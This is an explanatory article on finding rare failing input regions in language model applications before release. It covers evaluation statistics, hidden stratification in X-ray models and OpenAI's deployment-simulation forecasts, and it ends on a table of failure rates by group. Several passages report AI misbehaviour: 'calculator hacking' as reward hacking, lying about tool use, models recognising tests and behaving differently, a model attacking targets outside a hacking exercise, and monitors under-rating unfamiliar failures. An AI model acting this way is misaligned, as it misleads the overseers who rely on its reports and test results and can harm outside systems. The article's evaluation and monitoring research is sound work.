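# Finding the inputs on which a language model application fails before it is released

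## How a large evaluation set can hide a region where everything fails

A language model application is a language model together with everything its developers put around it: the written instructions, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the code that joins these parts. Examples include customer-service assistants, coding tools and systems that answer questions about a company's files. Users interact with the whole system, so developers test it as a whole.

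Before release, a team typically runs the application on a collection of inputs, called an evaluation set, and a grader decides which outputs are failures. The grader can be a person, a short program or another language model. *AI Evals*, a practical guide for engineers and product managers, distinguishes these tests from the benchmarks that model companies use to compare their models. A benchmark of graduate-level science questions may help a team pick a model, but a good score on it is weak evidence that an assistant will cancel the right order.

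The main result of an evaluation is usually one number, the share of inputs on which the application failed. Because this number is an average over thousands of inputs, it can look good even when the application fails almost every time on one kind of input. If the team misses this failure, users will find it after release, because they send far more inputs than any test contains.

Teams have several ways to find the problem sooner. They can replay recorded traffic. They can also divide the inputs into slices, which are subgroups that people choose or an algorithm finds, and report the results for each one. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. Teams can use adaptive search, choosing each new test input based on earlier results, or importance sampling, drawing failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then reweighting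 the results to recover the true rate. They can also release the application to a few users first. Most teams combine these methods, and the debate is over how to split a limited testing budget among them.

### One bad kind of request in a million conversations

Suppose a customer-service assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month and fails on 2% of ordinary ones. When a customer wants a refund on an order paid for partly with a gift card, the refund tool returns two payments, but the assistant tells the customer about only one. These requests make up 0.2% of traffic, or 2,000 conversations a month, and the assistant fails on 95% of them.

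The assistant's input distribution is the whole mix of conversations it receives, each kind weighted by how often it occurs. The failure probability of an input is the chance that the assistant produces an unacceptable output when it runs on that input. Gift-card refunds are a failing region: a set of similar inputs on which the failure probability is far above the average. Leaving out one of the two payments is a failure mode, a recurring way of failing that has one cause and appears on many inputs. (So a region is a set of inputs, and a mode is a way of going wrong. One region can contain several modes, and one mode can turn up in several regions.)

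Now the team draws 5,000 conversations at random from the input distribution. This sample is representative, so its failure rate estimates the application's failure rate in use.

| | Gift-card refunds | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 95% | 2% | 2.19% |
| Failures a month | 1,900 | 19,960 | 21,860 |
| Expected items in a sample of 5,000 | 10 | 4,990 | 5,000 |
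| Expected failures in that sample | 9.5 | 99.8 | 109.3 |

The defect raises the overall failure rate from 2.00% to 2.19%, which is hard to notice because the shift is smaller than the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate. For pass/fail scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of items. Here it is 0.21 percentage points, so the defect's 0.19-point shift is less than the score would typically move if the team drew a fresh sample. The team would need about 24,000 items for the shift to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even then, they would have to know to expect a rate of 2.00%, which they couldn't learn from the data.

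The evaluation set does contain evidence of the problem, however. About 109 items fail, and nine or ten of them are gift-card refunds. (The count varies between samples, and about 3% of samples this size contain four gift-card refunds or fewer.) Gift-card refunds make up 0.2% of the traffic but 8.7% of the failures, which is 43 times their share of the traffic. The overall failure rate of 2.2% looks respectable and doesn't reveal this pattern, but someone who reads the failures and sorts them by what went wrong will find nine or ten that are nearly identical.

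*AI Evals* recommends this kind of reading as the core of the work. A person who knows the users reads traces (complete records of a conversation, with every tool call and retrieved document), writes free-form notes on what went wrong, groups the notes into categories and counts them. The guide suggests starting with roughly 100 diverse traces and reading at least the first 30 by hand. For a region this small, how the team chooses those 100 matters a lot. A random sample of all traffic has an 82% chance of containing no gift-card refunds, while a sample of the 109 failures will contain eight or nine. Aiming for diversity, as the guide advises, also helps, provided that gift-card refunds look different from other refunds to the person or program choosing the traces.

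Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, found similar proportions in a real but very small system. Zhang trained two kinds of model to put Japanese verbs into the past tense, and both got about 97% of them right. One irregular type, in which the stem ends in *e* and the consonant doubles before the suffix, accounted for only 37 of the 3,958 verbs (0.9%) but 30% of one model's errors and 43% of the other's. These are 34 and 48 times its share of the data. There were only 104 errors in all, but both models failed disproportionately often on this type, and that pattern is not visible in the overall accuracy of 97%.

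### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The best-known demonstration comes from radiology. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied models that read X-rays. They used the term "hidden stratification" for when the data contain unlabelled subsets and the model does badly on some of them.

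The most striking example is pneumothorax, air in the chest that can collapse a lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. An existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 on pneumothorax. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. When the test X-rays were relabelled to record whether a drain was present, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

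The model had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the drains used to treat pneumothorax, so it did worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. Its overall score still looked fine, at 0.87, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. A test set ten times larger from the same source would have had about the same proportion of cases with drains, so it would have produced about the same score with a narrower error bar.

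The hip-fracture result in the same paper is closer to the gift-card example because the model's average performance was very high. It had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it caught only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle. Both groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the model missed about 10% of the fractures in each, compared with 2% overall, which makes it much less reliable for those patients.

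Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also ran a controlled version on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs with 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower ones. They trained a model only on the broad classes. Its accuracy on the worst narrow class could trail its accuracy on the broad class by more than 30 percentage points. To check that this was not chance, they shuffled the narrow labels at random, and the variation between groups fell by 66% on average. They then removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only 4 points because, as with the gift-card refunds, the average included many cases outside the failing group.

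Not every model has such a weak spot. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray system on 2,557 studies. The system's AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and performance held up in every subgroup they examined, including films with and without drains. They could check this because three specialist radiologists had marked each film for drains, fractures and other features. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise says that whoever assembles a test set should mark the relevant subsets in it and keep the metadata that identifies them.

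The problem remains unsolved when nobody recorded the feature that the failing inputs share. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard practice of splitting results by recorded attributes cannot detect differences in the image signal that no clinical log contains. Some algorithms search for weak groups automatically, with mixed success. For language models, the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of single aggregate scores and adds that the standard industry leaderboards rarely publish results by group.

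### When the sample contains nothing from the region

So far the evaluation set has at least included some gift-card refunds. It may not. If a region has share q of the traffic, one random item misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent items all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^n.

For the gift-card region, q is 0.002. A set of 500 items misses it entirely 37% of the time, but only about one in 22,000 sets of 5,000 items does, which is a good argument for large evaluation sets. They become much less reliable as regions get rarer. If the region's share is 0.01%, or 100 conversations a month, a set of 5,000 items misses it 61% of the time, and the assistant can mishandle three customers a day without the test showing any of these failures.

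Even if none of the 5,000 items in an evaluation set fails, the true failure rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 5,000 items, 3/n is 0.06%, so a result with no failures rules out any higher failure rate at 95% confidence. At a million requests a month, a rate of 0.06% would still produce 600 failures a month.

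The bound also applies only to the average failure rate. After a clean result on 5,000 items, those 600 failures could still be isolated accidents, or they could all come from one kind of request that comes in 600 times a month and fails every time.

Kaur applies the rule to published safety tests. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model complies with fewer than 0.57% of such requests. To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, a test needs 299 items if the true failure rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that a few hundred items are good evidence about common failures, which seems right, but it is a problem when a team uses them as evidence about rare ones.

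### Why more items may not help

All of this assumes that the evaluation items are drawn independently from the real input distribution. Often they aren't, and then adding more items can help very little.

The region may be missing from the source of the test items. Suppose the team draws its 5,000 items from last spring's logs, and the shop began to accept part-payment by gift card in June. Then q is zero in the source, (1 − q)^n is 1, and a set of any size drawn from those logs will miss the region. Kaur states more generally that, without some assumption linking the test source to real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

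It is easy to remove a region by accident, or for convenience. One version of SafetyBench, a Chinese-language safety test, has 2,100 questions. Its makers took out items with highly sensitive keywords so that the set would get past the filters of commercial model services. That is a sensible thing to do, and it also means that a model's score on this version says nothing about questions with those keywords. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public log of chatbot use. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. (These benchmarks imitate attackers, and the log records mostly ordinary use, so some gap is to be expected. Kaur says as much.)

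Near-copies are a subtler problem. Many teams build a large set by writing a modest number of templates and generating variants of each, with different names, dates and wordings. If the assistant fails on one variant, it will probably fail on the others, so each extra variant adds less information than an independent item would. The standard correction is to divide the number of items by the design effect to get the effective sample size. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template.

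If a team generates 10 variants from each of 500 templates, and results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 5,000 items therefore give about as much information on the assistant's failure rate as 610 independent ones, and the standard error is nearly 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.21. The variants help even less with finding a failing region, because if gift-card refunds are not among the 500 templates, they are not among the 5,000 items either. If the team drew the templates at random from traffic, the chance of missing the region is 37%, the same as with a 500-item set, however many variants the team generates.

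The example assumes a correlation of 0.8, but published values vary a good deal. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 2,400 outputs, 20 for each prompt. Even with a correlation of only 0.258, they were worth just 407 independent outputs. Miller computed standard errors with and without the correction on three public benchmarks. On DROP, where many questions share one passage of text, the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. At that level, the 5,000 items in the example would be worth about 1,400. Variants that change only a name or a date should be more alike than translations, so 0.8 is plausible for them, but a team can measure the correlation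 from its own results.

A team often stores a reference answer for each item, an example of a correct response, and the grader checks the output against it. Suppose the person who wrote the references for gift-card refunds also overlooked the second payment. The assistant's wrong answer then matches the wrong reference, and the item passes. Adding more gift-card refunds with references from the same person adds more false passes.

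Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report such labels in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal in the course of their work. A radiologist who reviewed the X-rays found the "abnormal" label on 92% of those with fractures but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. A model that calls diseased joints normal would therefore be marked correct about 40% of the time.

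Wrong references also make good outputs look like failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After the faulty labels in GSM8K were corrected, leading models of 2024 still failed on about 0.1% of the problems. At that failure rate, an evaluation set with 1% of its references wrong would show about ten false failures for every real one. Reviewers who keep finding that the reference was wrong will eventually stop checking the failures.

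### What an imperfect grader does to rare failures

Nobody reads 5,000 conversations after every change to the instructions, so the grader is often another language model, which also makes mistakes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the usual measures. Recall is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, and it is the only one of the three that drops sharply when failures are rare.

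Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are failures, and that the grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. In 100,000 outputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 1,998 of the 99,900 good outputs. Only about 4% of the 2,088 flagged outputs would be real failures, so a person would have to read about 23 flagged outputs to find each one. The measured failure rate would be 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate. To make even half of the flags correct, the team would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%.

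The same grader's flags are more often correct on the customer-service assistant, because that assistant fails more often. On the 5,000-item sample, the grader would flag about 196 outputs, half of them correctly. Eight or nine would be gift-card refunds, so that region makes up one flag in 23, compared with one failure in eleven or twelve without the false alarms.

In *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), language models scored how serious other models' errors were, and an expert rescored 100 of the responses. The model graders flagged every response that the expert considered severe, but only 18% of their flags were right. The published percentages imply only 11 flags and 2 severe errors, so both rates are rough estimates. Still, the pattern matches what the calculation predicts for a grader with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

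Asking the grader several times and taking a vote helps less than the number of verdicts suggests, because a grader that misjudges an output once tends to misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accounts for this by applying the design effect to repeated verdicts from one model. With a correlation of 0.5, ten verdicts carry about as much information as two independent ones.

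Grouping the flagged outputs is more promising. Real failures from a failing region cluster on one kind of request, and false alarms should be more scattered, but they can cluster too. In an audit of 340 verdicts, Wang found that a third were too harsh, and that the clearest of these fell into recognisable types, such as correct answers that were heavily hedged and correct numbers rounded differently from the reference. A cluster of similar flags can therefore come from a failure mode of either the application or the grader, and someone has to read a few of the outputs to tell which.

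### Three kinds of error tail

People who test applications often use "the tail" or "the error tail" to mean the rare failures that contribute little to the average. The term covers three different situations, and a test that works well for one can be useless for another.

Gift-card refund requests are rare, but the assistant fails on nearly all of them. Once the team has one such conversation, it can reproduce the failure whenever it wants, so the only difficulty is finding the first one.

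With a tail of rare outputs, by contrast, the input is ordinary and the application handles it correctly 49 times, then gets it wrong, because language models choose their words partly at random. The assistant's 2% failure rate on everything else could mean that every conversation carries a 2% risk, or that 2% of conversations fail every time and the others never do. Running each input once doesn't distinguish these cases, and even the error bar is the same. Miller splits the variance of a score into variance between questions and variance between repeated answers to the same question. For pass/fail results, the two always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate, however the failures are distributed.

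Rerunning the failed inputs separates persistent failures from accidental ones and takes few extra runs. If the team runs each of its 109 failed inputs ten more times, a gift-card refund will fail nine or ten times, while an input with a 2% failure probability has an 82% chance of not failing again. Kim and colleagues use a related method. They take a majority vote over many runs of the same maths problem, which removes the accidental errors and leaves the inputs on which the model fails persistently. These failures concentrate on a few input values.

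Published results do not always make clear whether they describe the failure rate per prompt or per response. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which gave a harmful response on 4 of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt, 1.2%, but not the rate per response, even though users receive individual responses.

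The remaining tail is one of severity, where failures may be no rarer overall than any others, but a few are far worse. An evaluation that counts every failure equally treats a slightly wrong delivery date the same as an invented refund policy. Wang built *ERRORQUAKE* to measure this difference. It puts 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and scores the severity of each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as a nonexistent court case). Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B, had almost the same error rate (60.7% and 59.2%), but Llama made 9,750 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions, while Qwen made 3,252.

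Those rates come from about 4,000 answers per model, so they represent roughly 39 severe errors versus 13. That is enough to believe there is a difference, but the scores come from model graders and include their false alarms, and many of the questions are traps, which is why the error rates are so high. The paper's summary measure, how steeply errors decline as severity rises, is also an imperfect guide to severe failures. Wang's leading example is a pair of models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, with equal error rates and very different steepness. Yet they make 4,261 and 4,260 severe errors per million, so a team that cares about severe failures would do better to count them directly.

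Severe errors are also hard to infer from mild ones. Wang tried to predict each model's severe errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. This may be partly because severe errors differ in kind from mild ones. Among the mildest errors that human raters classified, 71% were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications.

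## The case for replaying real traffic

The most direct way to learn how an application will fail in use is to run it on inputs from real users. A team draws a random sample of recent conversations, runs the new version on them and grades the results. Because the sample is representative, its failure rate estimates the rate users will see.

Random sampling also doesn't require knowing where the application is weak. Nobody at the shop suspected a problem with gift-card refunds, so nobody would have written a test for them, but a random sample of 5,000 conversations would still contain about ten. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, no matter how much it was tested beforehand.

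### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI has tried this on ChatGPT and calls the method deployment simulation. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
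2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add anything important to the list, then freeze the grader's instructions for every item on it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecasts came.

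The last step makes the evaluation a forecast that can turn out to be wrong. Steps 1 and 3 address unknown weak spots. According to Williams and colleagues, coverage then depends largely on whether enough conversations are replayed and whether the audit is sensitive enough to notice the failures in them.

The team tested the method on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so the test could not have found failures that only attachments trigger.

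The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts and statistical tests, meaning that it filed them publicly in advance. It filed a first set of forecasts before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The headline results use the second set.

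### Representative traffic against difficult prompts

OpenAI already had a deliberately hard test, called Challenging Prompts, built from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared it with the simulation on the harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

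Difficult prompts can mislead. None of the four models failed on any of the difficult extremism prompts, but the failure rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the difficult violent crime prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Testing a new model on old failures can show whether it repeats them, but gives little information about how it behaves on other prompts.

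However, this comparison covers only 13 cases, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses are the extremism ties. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The simulation also had no advantage in the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5. It was right in 8 of them, and the difficult prompts in 9.

Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a team deciding whether to release needs to know how far to trust the simulation when it forecasts a large change. According to the paper's published rates for harmful content, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 on 12 occasions and got the direction right in 10. That is still good, and probably the more useful figure.

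### How close the rates came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

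The preregistered test led to much the same conclusion. Its main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes, and the results did not support it. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence). A few categories show how uneven the forecasts were:

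| Flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best on lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. Forecast errors on fabricated facts hurt the score most, because the score gives heavy weight to errors in common categories. The grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, according to OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release), so some of that error may come from the measurement.

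Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the result. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat, and the simulation had a constant bias that mattered most where the real rate changed little. The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

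The team also preregistered a comparison of the simulation with rates estimated from the difficult prompts. The simulation scored better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected a mistake in the estimates after seeing the outcomes, so the paper does not treat this result as confirmation. With the forecasts filed before release, p was 0.13.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the best evidence for replaying real traffic, and also the worst failure that the method missed. It appeared with GPT-5.1, which would use its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behave as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

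No existing category covered this behaviour. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit, run on a simulated GPT-5.1, would have found it before the release. The users' messages in such a replay are ordinary requests, and the failure comes from the new model's responses. A replay can therefore reveal a failure mode that the old model never had, which is what a team most wants from a replay.

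But the team already knew about calculator hacking when it ran that audit, and the behaviour was fairly common. The paper calls the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in the traffic it studied, so there was no second case to test.

GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking was 11.0 per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall 85% to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the observed rate roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

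To find out where such errors come from, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the inputs are then the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates must come from the test environment. Comparing that replay with a replay of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of changed inputs. Errors from the test environment and from changed inputs can add up or partly cancel.

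The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. This is fairly good news, because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

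Before trusting a replay of the new version, any team can replay the current version on its own recorded conversations and check whether this reproduces the known failure rates. OpenAI did this for the GPT-5.6 release, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also now compares the new model's replay with the old model's replay, instead of with the old model's real rates, so that a bias common to both replays cancels out.

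Checking forecasts after release has proved harder to sustain. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after making its GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with the outcomes. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release for which it had published blind forecasts and then checked them.

### Models that recognise a test

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to distinguish from real use than written tests are. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the measured failure rate will then be wrong even if the inputs are well chosen.

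Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of each group of conventional tests. The conventional tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file named solution.py. The team also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about graders or oversight. These occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 62% of runs on tests for scheming and 76% of runs on tests for reward hacking.

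Test awareness seems to grow with training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a training run in which signs of it rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. By September 2026, the outside tester Apollo Research had found such signs in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model reasoned (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Because of those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the little misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence about the model either way.

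Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises. In 60 of the 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, these results are much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. The institute had not yet determined whether this was the case.

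A model can show signs of knowing that it is being tested even on replayed traffic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found such signs in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. The comparison is rough because several models produced the original traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of awareness in only 2.8% of the same replays. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed signs of awareness, the difference was about 57%, so awareness that the models put into words does not explain Astra's better result.

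Test awareness probably matters less for the shop, because an assistant that overlooks the second payment should overlook it in a test as well. It is a serious problem mainly for behaviour that a model might change when its input looks like a test, such as cheating or deception.

### Products with no traffic yet

A new product has no conversations to replay. OpenAI tested one substitute, WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with older ChatGPT models, gathered in 2023 and 2024 with users' consent. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

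*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at roughly its real rate, although the WildChat conversations were two to three years old. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour tied to longer tasks with tools as for the other categories. That is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

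Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, and compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial high-stakes scenarios. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. So difficult scenarios can rank models much as ordinary conversations do, even if they are poor at forecasting failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings are so similar. The WildChat ranking may reflect a tendency that extends to serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults.

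These results are about general chat, and WildChat is ChatGPT traffic, so they probably overstate how well the method works. Public data can help a shop choose a model that rarely invents facts, but it can't test a refund tool that only this shop has. Old chats between customers and human staff would be a closer substitute for the application's own traffic, which a limited release would soon supply.

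### Failures below the detection limit

A replay can find only failures that occur on the conversations it includes. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a replay of one million.

An unknown kind of failure has to appear more than once to be found. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that it would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in its audit of about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, it could rule out only new kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies (0.003%).

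The team assumed this sensitivity without measuring it, and a related experiment suggests caution. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a test of the monitor for its internal coding agents, in which OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at severity 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half at severity 3, the level at which people mainly review them. A monitor can therefore detect an unfamiliar failure but rate it too low for a person to review it.

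Defenders of replay reasonably answer that computing power is cheaper than the work of inventing tests, so a team can lower the limit by replaying more traffic. It can also use importance sampling to find rarer failures. But OpenAI recommends continuing adversarial testing alongside replay. The gift-card defect, at 190 failures per 100,000 conversations, is far above the limit. Replay is less suited to finding a defect that harms one customer in a million, and if the harm is severe enough, the team should look for it in other ways.

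### Tools that the replay has to imitate

The shop can't let a test version issue real refunds, so it has to imitate the refund tool. If the imitation returns one payment where the real tool returns two, the gift-card failure won't occur in the test.

OpenAI met this problem with coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. It solved this by using a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this simulator on about 120,000 internal tasks. They gave it the original conversation, so that it could return the same result for the same call, along with a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Without these aids, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.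 With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

Later figures are somewhat lower, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra, though the judge had also changed. More importantly, there is some evidence that the forecasts are accurate. The replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company.

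The shop's task is simpler because its logs contain what the refund tool returned in each conversation. The replay can reuse that recorded result as long as the new version makes the same call. Replay becomes difficult when the new version calls a different tool or changes the order of its steps.

### Users who change what they ask

Recorded conversations show what people asked of the old version. People may ask different things of a better one, and they will respond differently to its replies. OpenAI has the new model generate only the next reply, so this method can miss a failure that builds up over several of the new model's replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but describe those experiments as preliminary.

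For GPT-5.4, changed inputs contributed less to the error than the test environment did. The team also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this weekly variation, but it is still a reason to replay the most recent conversations available, which the team now thinks it should have done.

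All these releases were successive models in much the same product, and the paper warns against treating the results as evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. A new feature is such a change, and as with part-payment by gift card, the older logs contain no conversations about it. But the team knows the feature is coming, so it can write conversations about it and add them to the replay.

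## The case for dividing inputs into groups

Replaying real traffic gives the team one failure rate for everything the assistant does. Nobody should trust that average before breaking it down by group. Suppose the shop's million monthly conversations include 50,000 about refunds and 10,000 about orders paid for partly with a gift card. The defect affects only the 2,000 conversations in both groups.

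| Group | Conversations a month | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 2.19% |
| Refunds | 50,000 | 5.7% |
| Orders paid for partly by gift card | 10,000 | 20.6% |
| Refunds on those orders | 2,000 | 95% |

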